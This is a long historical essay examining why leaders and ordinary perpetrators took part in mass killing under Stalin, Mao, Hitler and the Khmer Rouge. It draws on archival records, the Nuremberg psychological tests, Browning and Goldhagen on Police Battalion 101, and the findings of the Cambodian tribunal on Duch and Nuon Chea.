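Stalin's successors kept the party, the secret police and the doctrine, but they never ordered another mass operation. Within a month of his death in March 1953, they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. They still used force when they thought their power was at risk. They shot the police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and in 1956 they sent troops to crush the Hungarian revolt, in which about 2,500 Hungarians died.

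Many of the same people were still in charge after Stalin's death. Vyacheslav Molotov had signed 372 of the surviving death lists, more than Stalin himself, and Kaganovich had signed 188. Together they had sent thousands of people to their deaths. In 1957 both men joined an attempt to depose Khrushchev. When it failed, Kaganovich telephoned Khrushchev to ask that he not be treated as people had been under Stalin. Khrushchev made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia and sent Kaganovich to manage a factory in the Urals. Neither went to prison, and both lived under the same doctrine for another three decades.

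This is strong evidence that Stalin himself mattered, but it doesn't fully isolate his influence. The steepest fall in executions came in his lifetime. By the official count, political executions dropped from 328,618 in 1938 to about 2,500 in 1939, though that count excludes the nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners shot on his orders in 1940. The party had also finished the most violent part of its programme, the abolition of private farming, so later leaders had no kulaks left to destroy.

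The kind of people who rose under Stalin may also have mattered. *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine* suggests that when a dictator demands constant proof of zeal, he punishes people with principles and promotes those who will do anything to get ahead. After he dies, the careerists want comfort and security, so they choose a leader who won't require such proof. On this theory, the doctrine remained official after Stalin's death but fewer people took it seriously, and this decline in fanaticism may partly explain why the killing fell.

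In China the change of ruler coincided more clearly with a change of belief. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies. In 1978 the party gave up mass class struggle and turned to economic growth. It still called itself Marxist-Leninist, but it had dropped the part of the doctrine that Mao used to justify the Cultural Revolution. The worst of the killing had ended by the early 1970s, before both changes, and some killing continued after them. The authorities executed thousands in an anti-crime campaign that began in 1983, and in June 1989 soldiers killed at least several hundred people in Beijing.

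Deng's career is a better test than the dates. In 1957 he directed the campaign against "rightists" for Mao. Once he held power himself, he cleared the great majority of its victims, though he still insisted the campaign had been necessary. Like Molotov, he persecuted on a much larger scale when he worked for someone else. But unlike Molotov, whose beliefs apparently stayed the same, Deng had changed his beliefs by the time he held power.

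### Terror under Lenin, and the power of one man

Soviet terror began under Lenin, so Stalin's character cannot explain all of it. Gregory traces both of its main tools to the first years of Bolshevik rule. In September 1918 a decree ordered the secret police to take merchants, priests and officers hostage and put them in concentration camps, and Lenin used troikas to punish enemies without a proper trial. Rachinsky adds that in 1922 Lenin helped decide the punishments of priests and rival socialists before their trials started. Estimates of the number of people the secret police executed in the civil war range from about 50,000 to well over 100,000. The title of Meduza's *‘Bolshevik politics was warfare’* (2023) quotes Ronald Grigor Suny, a biographer of the young Stalin, on the party's outlook.

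Lenin killed during a war in which his opponents also massacred civilians, and he could change course. In 1921, faced with peasant revolts and a famine, he stopped seizing grain, legalised private trade and let an American relief organisation feed millions of people. In 1932 Stalin denied that there was a famine, and in 1959 Mao punished the man who told him his policy was failing. All three professed certainty about Marxism, so certainty alone does not explain the difference. Lenin may have been less vain, or he may have been in a weaker position. In 1921 he ruled a ruined country, faced a mutiny at a naval base near Petrograd, and could hardly have fought another war with the peasants.

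The doctrine also contributed less directly, by holding that the party understood the laws of history, so opposition to it could only be an error or a crime. Lenin banned other parties, closed independent newspapers, put the courts under party control and in 1921 outlawed organised factions within the party itself. By 1937 nobody was left who could refuse Stalin. He sent Order 00447 to the Politburo for a vote, but Gregory says no member would have dared to oppose him. Gregory also recounts that in 1956 Khrushchev received an anonymous written question asking why he had let Stalin's crimes happen. Khrushchev asked who had written it. When nobody answered, he said the writer was afraid, just as Stalin's colleagues had been.

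In this sense doctrine made one man's character far more dangerous than it would have been in a state with courts and elections. Yet Marxism-Leninism did not make one-man rule inevitable. In October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, and he retired on a pension. By one account he said that evening that nobody could have dreamed of telling Stalin to retire.

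## Nazi Germany: conviction, cruelty and obedience

Historians have never found a written order from Hitler to murder the Jews of Europe, whereas Stalin signed hundreds of death lists. The closest document is a few lines on Hitler's private notepaper authorising the killing of mentally ill and disabled patients. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) reports that this programme had killed more than 70,000 people by mid-1941. Hitler hated paperwork and left much of the detail to subordinates. His own motives therefore explain less of the Nazi killing than Stalin's explain of the Soviet killing, and the motives of his inner circle and of the men who did the shooting matter more.

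### What Hitler believed and how he treated people

Hitler's antisemitism is on record from September 1919, when an army superior asked him to answer a soldier's question about the Jews. He replied that antisemitism based on emotion leads only to pogroms, while an "antisemitism of reason" would first take away the Jews' legal rights and finally remove them altogether. In January 1939 he told the German parliament that another world war would end in the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. The day before he killed himself in 1945, when he had nothing left to gain by it, he dictated a testament telling Germans to uphold the race laws.

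"Removal" probably meant expulsion in 1919. Until 1941 the regime pushed Jews to emigrate, and it considered shipping them to Madagascar. Hitler's belief that the Jews were a deadly enemy stayed fixed, and the regime acted on that belief even when doing so harmed its own interests. Late in 1941 the German governor of the Baltic region asked the ministry in Berlin whether he should spare Jewish workers whom the army needed. The ministry answered that economic considerations should not count. The SS did later keep some Jews alive for forced labour, though often only for a few months.

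The evidence of personal cruelty is more mixed. Five historians rated Hitler high on sadism, and Speer said Hitler enjoyed the film of the July 1944 plotters' deaths. But Kershaw describes Hitler as slow to turn on his associates. Hitler agreed to the 1934 purge of the SA, the party's private army, only late and reluctantly, after Himmler and Göring had prepared it, and he thought Stalin must be mad to purge his own party. He also let his late mother's Jewish doctor, Eduard Bloch, emigrate in 1940. As far as historians know, he never visited a death camp, and Stalin likewise stayed away from executions.

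Hitler was vengeful, and he blamed the Jews for Germany's defeat in 1918. His temperament may help explain why he never let go of that grievance. But his doctrine turned a grievance about a lost war into a reason to kill children in Poland and Greece.

### Plan or competition

Historians have long disagreed about how this belief became a programme of murder. Intentionalists emphasise Hitler's aims. Lucy Dawidowicz argued in *The War Against the Jews* (1975) that he had conceived the murder of the Jews by the end of the First World War and then waited for his chance. Functionalists such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen thought the programme developed without such a plan. In their account, rival officials deported Jews to places that had no room for them, then looked for increasingly brutal ways out of the crisis they had created, until local killings grew into a general programme.

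Kershaw combines the two views. He borrows a phrase from Werner Willikens, a food ministry official, who said in a routine speech in 1934 that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted from above, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Officials who guessed his wishes correctly could expect approval afterwards. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the London Review of Books, describes how Hitler often watched a policy emerge from a subordinate and then adopted it as his own irrevocable decision.

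Kershaw shows how this worked in the parts of Poland that Germany annexed. Hitler told the regional party chiefs there that he asked only for their territories to be completely German within ten years. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to reach this goal first. Greiser recommended killing 100,000 Jews in his region, the Warthegau. In May 1942 he also proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials worried about secrecy and wanted to consult Hitler, but Greiser saw no need because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgement.

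People could take part in this competition without being believers. Kershaw's examples include businessmen who questioned a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry and people who denounced their neighbours to settle a score. But careerists could get ahead by proposing harsher measures against Jews only because they knew what Hitler wanted. If his views had been vague or changeable, the same rivalry could have pulled policy in several directions. Kershaw's synthesis therefore depends on the intentionalists' evidence about Hitler's beliefs, even though it rejects the idea of an early master plan.

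The timing of the decision also fits a mixture of the two. According to Joseph Goebbels's diary, Hitler told party leaders on 12 December 1941 that the world war had come and that the annihilation of the Jews must follow. By then German units had already shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, and the first death camp had opened in Greiser's region a few days earlier.

Historians cannot compare Nazi Germany under Hitler and after him, as they can the Soviet Union under Stalin and his successors, because the Nazi regime surrendered eight days after Hitler's death. Kershaw doubts that it could have outlived him in any case. The Soviet party's doctrine existed apart from Stalin, but from the mid-1920s Nazi orthodoxy meant loyalty to Hitler, who never allowed any body that might choose a successor. Hitler's character and doctrine are therefore harder to separate than Stalin's.

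### The Nuremberg tests

In 1945 the Allies held most of the surviving Nazi leaders in one prison at Nuremberg, and two Americans there decided to test them. Douglas Kelley, the prison psychiatrist, was an expert on the Rorschach inkblot test but needed a translator. Gustave Gilbert, a psychologist, spoke German but had little experience with such tests. According to The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind*, Kelley tested eight prisoners and Gilbert tested sixteen, including five whom Kelley had already tested, so together they examined 19 men.

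In a Rorschach test, the subject looks at ten inkblots, says what each might be, and then explains what in the blot suggested it. Testers score how the subject uses form, colour and shading, as well as what the subject sees. The psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale (2013), in *Anatomy of Malice*, quotes some Nazi leaders' answers to the second card. Speer saw a butterfly, Göring saw two dancing figures, and Rudolf Hess saw two men talking about a crime, with blood on their minds.

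The prisoners also took intelligence tests. Famous Trials lists scores for the 21 defendants in the dock, from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted. These scores average 128, well above the population average of 100. The men could understand what they were signing, but we cannot infer from the scores why they signed it.

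Kelley and Gilbert agreed that the prisoners were sane but disagreed about almost everything else. Kelley thought they were aggressive, self-centred men with little conscience, like men found "behind big desks" in any country. Gilbert called them narcissistic psychopaths. He already considered Göring a moral coward, and told him that trying to flick the red ink off a Rorschach card had revealed this cowardice.

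In *Oh Those Crazy Cards Again* (2001), the political psychologist José Brunner finds that the two sides differed more over labels than over the substance of their diagnoses. Kelley's conclusion is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a ruthless, self-centred man without much conscience has strong dark traits whether or not a psychiatrist calls him a psychopath. Kelley's view that such men are common counts against the idea that the Nazi leaders were a rare kind of monster, but their callousness could still have been essential.

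Gilbert's records remained unpublished until 1975, when Florence Miale and Michael Selzer read them as the work of "distinctly savage and devilish" psychopaths. Molly Harrower, a leading Rorschach expert, suspected that knowing whose records they were reading had influenced them. She sent ten other experts an unlabelled mixture of records from the war criminals, Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients. Dimsdale recounts that the experts sorted the records by how well each person functioned, and none picked out the Nazis as a group. Harrower then told them which records belonged together and offered a list of possible groups. They took the Nazis for clergymen, prominent people or a cross-section of the middle class, and some took the patients for political assassins.

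*Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals* (Zillmer, Archer and Castino, 1989) used a standardised system and computer software to rescore the tests of men whom the court had sentenced to death or life imprisonment. No single disorder fitted them all. Estimates of how many were disturbed still vary. An interview published by Facing History and Ourselves places everyone except Streicher well within the normal range, but The Paris Review reports that Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, was also found to be "markedly disturbed".

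These results are good evidence that leading Nazis did not all share one personality, but much weaker evidence against a moderate excess of cruel men among them. Even if one senior Nazi in ten was a sadist and the test could identify every one, it would find no more than one sadist in a random group of 19 about 42 per cent of the time. The Rorschach is also not a test of sadism, and these men took it in solitary confinement while awaiting trial for their lives.

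The defendants were also not a random group. Hitler, Himmler, Goebbels and Reinhard Heydrich, who had run the security police, were all dead, while those on trial included two admirals and a radio commentator. Concentrating on a few colourful prisoners makes the sample even less representative. In a review excerpted in Mosaic's *Putting the Third Reich on the Couch* (2016), David Mikics criticises Dimsdale's later book for choosing what seem to be the four most abnormal men, when most of the defendants lied and were evasive in ordinary ways.

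### Eichmann in Jerusalem and in Argentina

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, escaped to Argentina. Israeli agents captured him in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him the following year. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt described him as neither a fanatic nor a sadist. In her account, he spoke in clichés, could not see anything from another person's point of view, and seemed to have no motive beyond getting promoted. She called this the "banality of evil". If she was right, a man could help to murder millions without strong convictions or any taste for cruelty. Arendt did not think this excused Eichmann, and she supported the death sentence.

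Eichmann had an obvious reason to present himself in court as a dull clerk. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth compares that performance with his notes from Argentina and the transcripts of his long conversations there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Arendt had seen only a small part of this material. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he regretted nothing. He said that if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews he believed had lived in Europe, he would be satisfied that they had destroyed an enemy.

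Stangneth shows that Sassen and his friends hoped to prove that the Holocaust was an exaggeration or had happened behind Hitler's back. Eichmann was telling them what they did not want to hear, which makes it less likely that he was boasting to fellow Nazis. His conduct during the war also fits the transcripts. When the Hungarian government halted the deportations in July 1944, he kept trying to restart them, and that November he had tens of thousands of Jews marched from Budapest towards Austria.

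Stangneth's evidence makes it very hard to see Eichmann as a man without convictions. He was also ambitious, and Kershaw treats his rise from a menial job as a classic case of working towards the Führer. Christopher Browning, a historian of the Holocaust, remarked that Arendt's concept was important but Eichmann was the wrong example of it. Some officials in the railways and finance offices were probably as thoughtless as the man she described.

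### Reserve Police Battalion 101

On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp, in tears, told the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 that they had to kill the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward. The battalion shot around 1,500 people that day.

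Browning reconstructed these events in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements that 210 of the policemen gave to West German investigators in the 1960s. Most were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, many of them working class, who had grown up before Hitler took power. More of them dropped out once the shooting began, by asking for another job or hiding. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided killing, so at least 80 per cent kept killing. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

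Fear of punishment does not explain why the policemen killed, because those who refused suffered nothing worse than insults and unpleasant duties. Browning puts more weight on conformity. A policeman who refused left the horrible work to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Deference to authority, ambition and years of propaganda made it easier to go along, and killing became routine with practice.

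Daniel Goldhagen used the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they thought it was right. In his view, German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, which Hitler only had to unleash. He argues that reluctant men would not have behaved as these policemen did. Some posed for photographs with their victims and volunteered to hunt for Jews hiding in the forests, and one captain brought his pregnant bride to watch a ghetto clearance.

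Much of the dispute is about which statements to trust. The policemen were under criminal investigation, so they had good reason to claim they had felt disgust and to avoid mentioning any hatred of Jews. Goldhagen disregarded such claims unless other evidence supported them. Browning objected that this rule removes most of the evidence of reluctance before the analysis begins. He also pointed out that the battalion included 14 men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German political culture. They seem to have behaved much like the rest of the battalion, although very little testimony about them survives.

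Browning is more convincing on why most of the men took part at Józefów, and the Luxembourgers are hard to explain with a theory based on German culture. But conformity does not explain why some men volunteered.

Neither historian thinks that most of the policemen began as sadists. Browning's account of Lieutenant Hartwig Gnade suggests that cruelty can also be a result of killing. In 1941 Gnade escorted a trainload of Jews to Minsk and took his men home on a night train so that they would not have to help shoot the prisoners. The following summer he got drunk, picked out elderly Jews with beards, and made them crawl naked to their grave while his men beat them with clubs.

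### What the SS counted as a crime

In principle, the SS opposed needless cruelty like Gnade's. In a speech to senior SS officers at Posen on 4 October 1943, Himmler said that what happened to a Russian or a Czech did not interest him in the slightest. If 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. But he also said that the SS would never be "rough and heartless when it is not necessary". In the best-known part of the speech, he spoke openly about exterminating the Jews and praised his men for having stood among heaps of corpses and remained "decent". He said that they had the right to kill the Jews but no right to steal even a cigarette from them.

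A year earlier Himmler had given SS judges a similar rule for men who killed Jews without orders. If a man's motive was political, the judges should punish him only if discipline required it. If it was selfish, sadistic or sexual, they should punish him, if necessary for murder.

Max Täubner was a junior SS officer whose repair unit murdered hundreds of Jews in Ukraine in 1941 without orders. The Holocaust History Project reproduces parts of the judgment against him of 24 May 1943. The court declined to punish Täubner for killing Jews "as such", because "the Jews have to be exterminated". It also excused him for taking on a task that belonged to special units, because it found that real hatred of the Jews had driven him. But it condemned him for letting his men behave "like a savage horde", and for having photographs of the killings developed in shops and showing them to his wife and friends.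 He was sentenced to ten years in prison, but Himmler pardoned him in January 1945.

Both documents are strong evidence of official doctrine, because Himmler and the judges were addressing insiders and had no need to appear humane to outsiders. The doctrine required murder and treated pleasure in it as a fault. It did not require men to kill without emotion, since the court counted hatred in Täubner's favour. The judgment also helps decide when cruelty goes beyond what a doctrine demands, because the SS itself ruled that Täubner had gone too far.

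They are weak evidence of how the SS behaved in practice. On 1 June 1943 the court dropped the cases against Täubner's men. One of them, Walter Müller, had torn small children from their mothers and held them up with his left hand while he shot them with his right. The court called the men's guilt slight because they had acted on Täubner's orders.

In the camps and ghettos, commandants were rarely held accountable for cruelty alone. Amon Göth shot prisoners at will in the Płaszów camp for more than a year before the SS arrested him in September 1944, chiefly for stealing. Zillmer, Harrower and colleagues (1995), in *The Quest for the Nazi Personality*, describe the trial of Josef Schwammberger, who ran a ghetto in the Polish town of Przemyśl. A survivor, Samuel Nussbaum, testified in 1992 that he and Schwammberger had come across a wounded Jew lying in the street and begging for water, and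 that Schwammberger had turned the man over with his foot and shot him in the head. The motive could have been sadism or only contempt, and we can't determine which from Himmler's speech.

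## The Khmer Rouge leaders' motives in the tribunal record

Unlike Stalin's and Mao's closest colleagues, two of Pol Pot's had to explain themselves to an independent court, as did the man who ran his main prison. They appeared before the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a special court within the Cambodian legal system with Cambodian and foreign judges. According to the ECCC's *Judgement* (2010) in its first case, Cambodia asked the United Nations for help in 1997, and the two signed an agreement in 2003. The court could try only senior Khmer Rouge leaders and those most responsible for the regime's crimes, and only for acts committed between 17 April 1975, when the Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh, and 6 January 1979, the day before Vietnamese troops took the city.

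Pol Pot died in 1998, so the court never tried him. A year earlier he had ordered the murder of Son Sen, his former security chief, whom he suspected of negotiating with the government. The gunmen also killed about a dozen of Son Sen's relatives.

The court convicted only three men. Kaing Guek Eav, who used the name Duch, had run S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh for suspected traitors. Nuon Chea had been Pol Pot's deputy in the Communist Party of Kampuchea, and Khieu Samphan had been head of state. Ieng Sary, the foreign minister, died during his trial, and the judges found his wife, Ieng Thirith, unfit to stand trial because she had dementia. The record is therefore detailed on Duch, less detailed on Nuon Chea, and thin on Pol Pot.

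### What a criminal court has to prove

A criminal court decides what a defendant did and what he intended, but it does not have to decide why he intended it. Suppose three district officials each order the killing of every Vietnamese family in their area. One believes the Vietnamese are a racial poison, another thinks they are spies, and the third wants a promotion. If all three meant to destroy the group, judges can convict them all of genocide without establishing their motives.

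Even intent can be hard to establish. To convict Duch of political persecution, the five trial judges had to find that he personally meant to discriminate against the regime's supposed enemies. Four of them inferred this largely from his eagerness. Judge Silvia Cartwright accepted the same facts but thought they proved only that he was a loyal and efficient official who knew the policy was discriminatory. She pointed out that the party leadership decided who the enemies were, and that Duch had never seen the secret decision of March 1976 that gave various party and army bodies the right to kill. The appeal judges sided with the majority. That settles Duch's legal guilt, but a historian could still reasonably share Cartwright's view of his intent.

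In the case against Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, the judges relied on joint criminal enterprise, which makes people who share a criminal purpose responsible for the crimes that further it. They therefore had to say what the leaders were jointly trying to do, a question much closer to ideology. But the finding attributes one purpose to the whole leadership, so it can't show which leaders believed in that purpose and which went along out of fear.

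The standard of proof also matters, because a court that fails to find an intent may only have lacked the documents to prove it. The court split the case into two trials. The first, which dealt mainly with the forced evacuation of Phnom Penh, ended in 2014 with life sentences for both men. On appeal the judges upheld the sentences but reversed some convictions, as Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Supreme Court Chamber Upholds Life Sentence, Reverses Conviction in Part* reports. These included convictions for a massacre of officials and soldiers of the defeated Khmer Republic, which the judges reversed because the evidence did not establish that the leaders had a policy of killing them. At the second trial the judges heard more evidence and did find a policy of targeting such people.

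### Revolution and race

The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) gives the findings of the second trial, in which the judges heard 185 people. They concluded that the leaders shared the purpose of carrying out a rapid socialist revolution through a "great leap forward", a phrase borrowed from Mao. The revolution was meant to build the country, defend it from enemies and create an "atheistic and homogenous Khmer society" of worker-peasants. The leaders pursued this through five policies: moving people out of towns and between regions, putting them to work in cooperatives and on construction sites, running prisons and execution sites, targeting particular groups, and controlling marriage. The indictment also alleged that they meant to defend the party "by whatever means necessary", which is very close to the third part of the definition of ideological fanaticism.

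The marriage policy is a good example of harm that needs no cruel motive. The leaders wanted a larger population within 10 to 15 years, so officials took over the parents' role in choosing spouses. After the wedding, militiamen watched the couples to make sure they had sex, and officials threatened those who did not with punishment or death. The policy's designers wanted more births and were indifferent to what it did to the couples.

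The tribunal's findings on the Vietnamese are the best evidence that the leaders cared about race. Until late 1976 the regime expelled people of Vietnamese origin, and from April 1977 it set out to destroy those who remained. Officials believed that Vietnamese ethnicity passed through the mother, so in mixed families they targeted a Vietnamese mother and her children but spared the Khmer father. If the father was Vietnamese, they spared the mother and children. The war with Vietnam could explain why a frightened government would arrest Vietnamese adults, but not why a child's life depended on which parent was Vietnamese.

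Local Khmer Rouge authorities banned the Cham, a Muslim minority, from praying, burned their Korans and made them eat pork. Two Cham communities rebelled in the autumn of 1975, and the regime then scattered the Cham of the East Zone among Khmer villages. In 1978, at a security centre in the village of Trea, officials checked which prisoners were Cham, killed them and spared the rest.

The judges ruled that the regime had committed genocide against both the Vietnamese and the Cham. They found that Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan shared the intent to destroy the Vietnamese, but they could not establish that either man shared the intent to destroy the Cham. They convicted Nuon Chea of genocide against the Cham only as a superior who had reason to know of it, and they did not convict Khieu Samphan of it.

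Nuon Chea died in August 2019 while his appeal was pending, and the ECCC's *Trial 002/02* records that the court then ended the case against him. Khieu Samphan's appeal went ahead. At a hearing on 22 September 2022 (ECCC, 2022), the appeal judges upheld his conviction for genocide of the Vietnamese and, as the ECCC's *Case 002/02* notes, his life sentence.

The historian Ben Kiernan argued in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996) that race mattered more than class in the Khmer Rouge leaders' thinking. The verdict supports his view in the case of the Vietnamese. He also estimated that about a third of the Cham died, compared with about a fifth of the whole population. But the great majority of the dead were ethnic Khmer, including monks, townspeople and the party's own members. The judges described a single aim of abolishing all ethnic, national, religious, racial, class and cultural differences. If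 they were right, the two explanations partly overlap, because the regime saw both a Vietnamese fisherman and a Khmer banker as obstacles to a uniform society.

### Traitors, real and imagined

Most of the prisoners at S-21 were the regime's own soldiers and officials, so race does not explain what happened there. Nuon Chea said they were traitors. In court, according to the Phnom Penh Post, he said that the party had been divided, that some zones had acted on their own, and that the zone leaders Sao Phim and Ruos Nhim had attempted a coup. The Phnom Penh Post's *Nuon Chea team files appeal* reports that his lawyers described "competing, equally strong, factions" and denied that he had made the final decisions or taken an active part in running S-21. In *Nuon Chea’s Closing Brief in Case 002/02*, filed with the ECCC, they treated the prisons and purges as part of a policy of national defence.

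Nuon Chea had also talked about traitors before his arrest. For about a decade he gave interviews to Thet Sambath, a Cambodian journalist who had lost his parents and a brother under the Khmer Rouge and for years did not tell him so. In *Enemies of the People* (2009), a documentary by Sambath and the British film-maker Rob Lemkin, Nuon Chea says that he and Pol Pot decided to have traitors killed because the traitors would otherwise have taken over the party. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Case 001* lists an April 2010 order in which the investigating judges agreed to try to obtain the film. His statement to Sambath is more credible than his lawyers' later denials, because it incriminated him and he could easily have put all the blame on Pol Pot, who was dead. It also suggests that he still believed the traitors were real, though by then he had had more than twenty years to settle on a version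 of events he could accept.

Sambath and Lemkin also interviewed a man who seemed to confirm the plot. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor summarises a courtroom argument about him. In Lemkin's transcripts, he describes attending meetings against Pol Pot and names other plotters. When court staff showed him the transcripts, he said he had not been at the meetings and did not know the people named.

Some of the defence's account is true. The judges found that Cambodia and Vietnam were in armed conflict from May 1975. The zones had their own troops, and when the purge reached the East Zone in 1978, some of its commanders fought back and fled to Vietnam. One of them, Heng Samrin, later presided over Cambodia's parliament. He might have known whether there had been a plot. Nuon Chea's lawyers repeatedly asked the court to hear him, but it never did.

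Sao Phim, however, did not act like the leader of a coup. According to Kiernan, who draws on interviews with East Zone survivors, Sao Phim thought at first that others were acting behind Pol Pot's back, and he set off to appeal to him. He killed himself in June 1978 after Pol Pot sent troops instead.

The judges agreed with the prosecution that the leaders had directed the purges themselves. They found that Nuon Chea supervised Duch directly from August 1977, chose people for arrest, and ordered executions of individuals and large groups. They also counted Sao Phim, Ruos Nhim and other purged leaders as members of the joint criminal enterprise until their arrest or death. On this view, Pol Pot and Nuon Chea killed men who shared their goals. That would also fit van der Maat's theory that leaders use mass killing to break their rivals.

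Nuon Chea read the confessions from S-21 and ordered changes to some of them. This suggests that he was not simply trying to find out who the spies were. He could still have been certain that a conspiracy existed and treated each confession as a political document, to be corrected when it named the wrong people. The confessions are worthless as proof of a plot, because Duch told interrogators to connect prisoners with the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam. One survivor, Bou Meng, testified that he had not known what the CIA was.

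The American historian David Chandler, who gave expert evidence at Duch's trial, attributes the purges to revolution and paranoia. In *Voices from S-21* (1999), which the judges quoted, he argues that a continuous revolution needs a continuous supply of enemies. In a small party whose members look like everyone else, the search for enemies can destroy the party. In his view nothing could stop the killing at S-21, because the leaders' paranoia "had no limits". The ECCC's *Summary of Appeal Judgement* (2012) in Duch's case similarly finds that, as the revolution went on, the regime took people to S-21 without any coherent political justification. The appeal judges therefore declined to call the treatment of these later victims political persecution and called it a "reign of terror".

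In *Why Did They Kill?* (2005), the anthropologist Alexander Hinton adds an explanation from Cambodian society, where people advanced as followers of a powerful patron, in networks that Cambodians call strings. If the leaders came to distrust a zone chief, they also had reason to distrust everyone he had promoted. Duch's staff did search for "strings" of traitors, and the arrests spread from patrons to their followers.

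It's harder to say how much of the paranoia came from doctrine and how much from Pol Pot himself. Arendt argued that people who believe their theory cannot be wrong have to blame saboteurs for each failure, and E-International Relations quotes Pol Pot warning of "ugly microbes" inside the revolution. But he had Son Sen killed in 1997, when he led only a remnant in the jungle and no longer had failed harvests to explain, which looks more like a habit of suspicion than doctrine. In an interview with the journalist Nate Thayer later that year, Pol Pot asked whether he looked like a savage person and said that his conscience was clear. He may well have meant it. The judges made no finding that he or Nuon Chea took pleasure in the torture.

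Khieu Samphan's motives are the least clear. The judges found that his position as head of state was largely symbolic, and they could not establish that he had the power to prevent or punish the crimes. He attended the leaders' meetings, praised their policies in speeches and ran indoctrination sessions, but he might have done all this out of belief, ambition or fear.

### Duch

Duch was a mathematics teacher before the revolution, and former pupils told the court that he had given free lessons to poor children. In the early 1970s he ran M-13, a Khmer Rouge prison in the countryside, then became deputy head and later head of S-21. The judges at his trial found that at least 12,272 people died there. The minimum in the later case against Nuon Chea was 11,742.

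His handwritten notes survive on many of the prison's papers. On one woman's confession he complained that she had said little, and he ordered 40 blows with a rattan stick. On another he called for "serious but moderate torture" until the prisoner stopped saying that she had gone to Vietnam with her grandfather to have his cancer treated. He wrote "Smash them to pieces" on a list of eight teenagers and nine children. "Smash" was the party's word for arresting, torturing and killing someone in secret.

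The notes are extremely callous, but the torture they order was meant to produce confessions. Duch divided his interrogators into a "cold" group that used no violence, a "hot" group that used it at once, and a "chewing" group that combined the two over a longer time. In a notebook that reflected Duch's teaching, an interrogator wrote that prisoners were to be beaten to make them talk, not to kill them, and were not to be beaten at all if the party forbade it. After guards killed a prisoner who had not finished confessing, Duch insisted on approving each execution himself. Once he was satisfied with a confession, his men took the prisoner away and killed him. Duch resembles the officer who stops the beating once he has a signed confession more than the sadist who continues it.

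Duch knew that much of what he sent to his superiors was false, so he does not fit the description of a believer hunting real spies either. He said he had obeyed orders under threat of death. The judges accepted that he may have feared for himself and his family towards the end, and his brother-in-law had been a prisoner at S-21. But they rejected his claim of duress because he had willingly helped to create the terror he said he feared, and he remained loyal to the movement after it lost power.

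Duch could also say no to his superiors. He had chosen Choeung Ek, outside the city, as the killing ground on his own authority. When they asked him to move it, he replied that someone might find the bodies buried there, and they gave way. In 1971, at M-13, he had argued for the release of a French prisoner, the anthropologist François Bizot, and saved his life. Bizot recalled in *The Gate* that Duch admitted to beating prisoners himself and said he could not bear their lying. If Bizot remembered correctly, Duch hit people out of anger and conviction. Bizot's account does not mention enjoyment.

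The investigating judges asked Françoise Sironi-Guilbaud and Ka Sunbaunat to assess Duch's psychology. The two experts found no mental disorder. They described a meticulous, rigid man who wanted recognition from his superiors and had found in Marxism the certainty he needed. They attributed his lack of empathy partly to Khmer Rouge training in suppressing emotion. They also thought he did more than his superiors expected to silence his growing doubts and fear of death. If so, some of the zeal that the judges took as a sign of shared intent came from weakening belief. This is hard to check because the experts met him about thirty years after the events, when he was facing trial and had good reason to mention his doubts.

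The trial judges gave Duch 35 years, and in 2012 the appeal judges raised this to life. *Duch sentenced to life in prison* (Di Certo, 2012) quotes the appeal judges on his "particular enthusiasm in the commission of his crimes". They meant his dedication to making the prison work better, which is different from enjoying what happened in it.

In the 1990s Duch taught in village schools under another name, and fellow villagers remembered him as gentle and hard-working. He was baptised in 1996 and became a lay pastor to 14 families. The experts thought that Christianity had replaced Marxism as his source of certainty. Devon Arthurs, Katsafanas's example, stayed dangerous after changing creeds, but Duch apparently harmed nobody after adopting a creed that did not require killing. The change of creed may not fully explain this, since he also no longer ran a prison. Still, it is hard to believe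 that a strong, lifelong taste for cruelty lay behind S-21 if it left no trace in his years as a teacher before and after.

### Interrogators, guards and village killers

Duch wanted staff whom nobody else had trained, so he asked Son Sen for permission to recruit about 60 poor, barely educated teenagers from Kampong Chhnang province, some only 15 or 16. He told the court that he had taught them class anger and that they "became from the gentle to become cruel". The staff also had good reason to be afraid, because Duch recommended the arrest of those he distrusted and could not recall his superiors ever refusing. The regime executed the women he had chosen to interrogate female prisoners.

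Lor, a former S-21 guard, told Hinton in an interview that his superior had asked whether he dared to kill, and that he had then killed one or two prisoners while others watched, to show that he could. In Hinton's view, such men cared about rank and how they looked to others, and Khmer Rouge propaganda made use of this. The Khmer Rouge also told poor peasants that the rich had injured them, drawing on a Cambodian idea of revenge that repays an injury with a much greater one. A man who kills for such revenge may feel satisfaction at his victim's suffering, but only because he thinks the victim deserves it.

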